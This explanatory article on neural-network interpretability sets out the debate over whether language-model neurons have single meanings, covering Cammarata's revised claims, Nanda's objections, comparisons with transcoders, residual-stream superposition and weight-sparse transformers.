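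His best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image model with a neuron that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers, including Cammarata, had long used it as evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. He now says it detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. These extra cases matter because anyone can invent a common description for two images after seeing them. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

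He also returned to GPT-2 XL, an older language model in which he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of neurons in 2023. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, with newer AI tools, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error is about four percentage points, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. thezvi points out that it would be wrong to describe the change as a jump from 1.7% to 90% on the same test.

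### Objections to the essay

Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition described earlier and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and several of its examples still look polysemantic. The neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" shows why it is hard to settle whether a neuron has a single meaning. Cammarata counts the chain of associations as one job because each link is related to the one before, but someone who requires a property common to all the inputs would count at least two.

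Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that a researcher may understand part of what a neuron does without being sure that nothing is missing. For example, a neuron that detects pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with another neuron. Descriptions of untrained networks can also score well, so auditing a randomised copy of Qwen3-32B by the same standard would show how much of the 90% depends on training.

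The essay promised a technical companion paper with more detail. In November, Shilov and colleagues cited a 2026 paper by Tigges and others on another Qwen model, in which short descriptions of neurons predict when those neurons activate strongly. The 2026 paper may be the promised companion or a separate study.

Some of the best evidence on the dispute comes from comparing neurons with transcoders, networks that learn to imitate an MLP layer using a large set of sparse features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treated the positive and negative activations of each gated neuron as separate units, and measured how easily each unit's activating examples could be distinguished from those of other units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations. Across the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably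 further than those of the transcoder features, and the neurons' weaker activations formed several distinct clusters.

This suggests both sides may be partly right. Most neurons could have one main function when strongly active and also respond weakly to other things. Whether those weak responses matter depends on their effect on the output, which labelling them cannot show.

### Rare features

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For each phrase, they chose the neuron and the transcoder feature that best distinguished it from other text, and checked whether the phrase was present where each was most active. The phrase was present for 75.6% of the transcoder features but for almost none of the neurons. The neurons could still distinguish the phrases quite well, so they probably respond to something broader that includes those phrases. In a Gemma model with many more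 neurons, the phrase was present for 20.1% of the neurons.

The toy model predicts superposition for rare features such as these phrases. Modular addition has no rare features, because every number is equally common, so it provides little evidence about how a language model handles them.

However, the model itself may not use every feature that a transcoder finds. When the researchers trained the transcoder again, the features that matched a single neuron tended to reappear, while the others varied much more. The others also agreed less well with how the real MLP responds to small changes in its input. The matching features were a minority, but made up over half of all feature activations in the later layers of many models. Barez and colleagues make the related point that methods of this kind can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

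### Clean neurons in a crowded residual stream

Even if every neuron had only one function, the residual stream could still be in superposition, because it is much narrower than the MLP layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and each MLP layer has 14,336 neurons, so the neurons' output directions have to overlap.

The overlap shrinks as the stream gets wider. Two random unit vectors in m dimensions have an average squared dot product of 1/m, so doubling the width halves that average. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (NeurIPS 2025), Liu, Liu and Gore connected this to a model's error. When their toy models stored far more features than they had dimensions, the error was roughly inversely proportional to width for many different distributions of feature frequency. They found a similar relation between residual width and loss in several families of open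 language models.

One would expect this if language models rely heavily on superposition in the residual stream. The evidence is indirect, because wider models also differ in other ways, such as having more neurons. It is compatible with Cammarata's estimate, which is about what neurons mean rather than the number of features in the stream.

### Training with few connections

Researchers can also make neurons simpler by restricting what they connect to. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and others at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can take input from only a few sources and affect only a few others.

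The team then removed as much of each model as they could without losing its ability to do certain simple tasks. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar training loss. One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit for this used two neurons in the first MLP layer, one that detected any opening quotation mark and one that distinguished the two types. An attention head then used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

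These neurons are as easy to describe as those in the 2-SAT model, although they come from a model trained on real code. However, a weight-sparse model must be larger and needs much more training computation to perform as well as an ordinary one. The result shows that a language model can learn simple circuits when training requires them, but we cannot infer from it how simple an ordinary model's neurons are.
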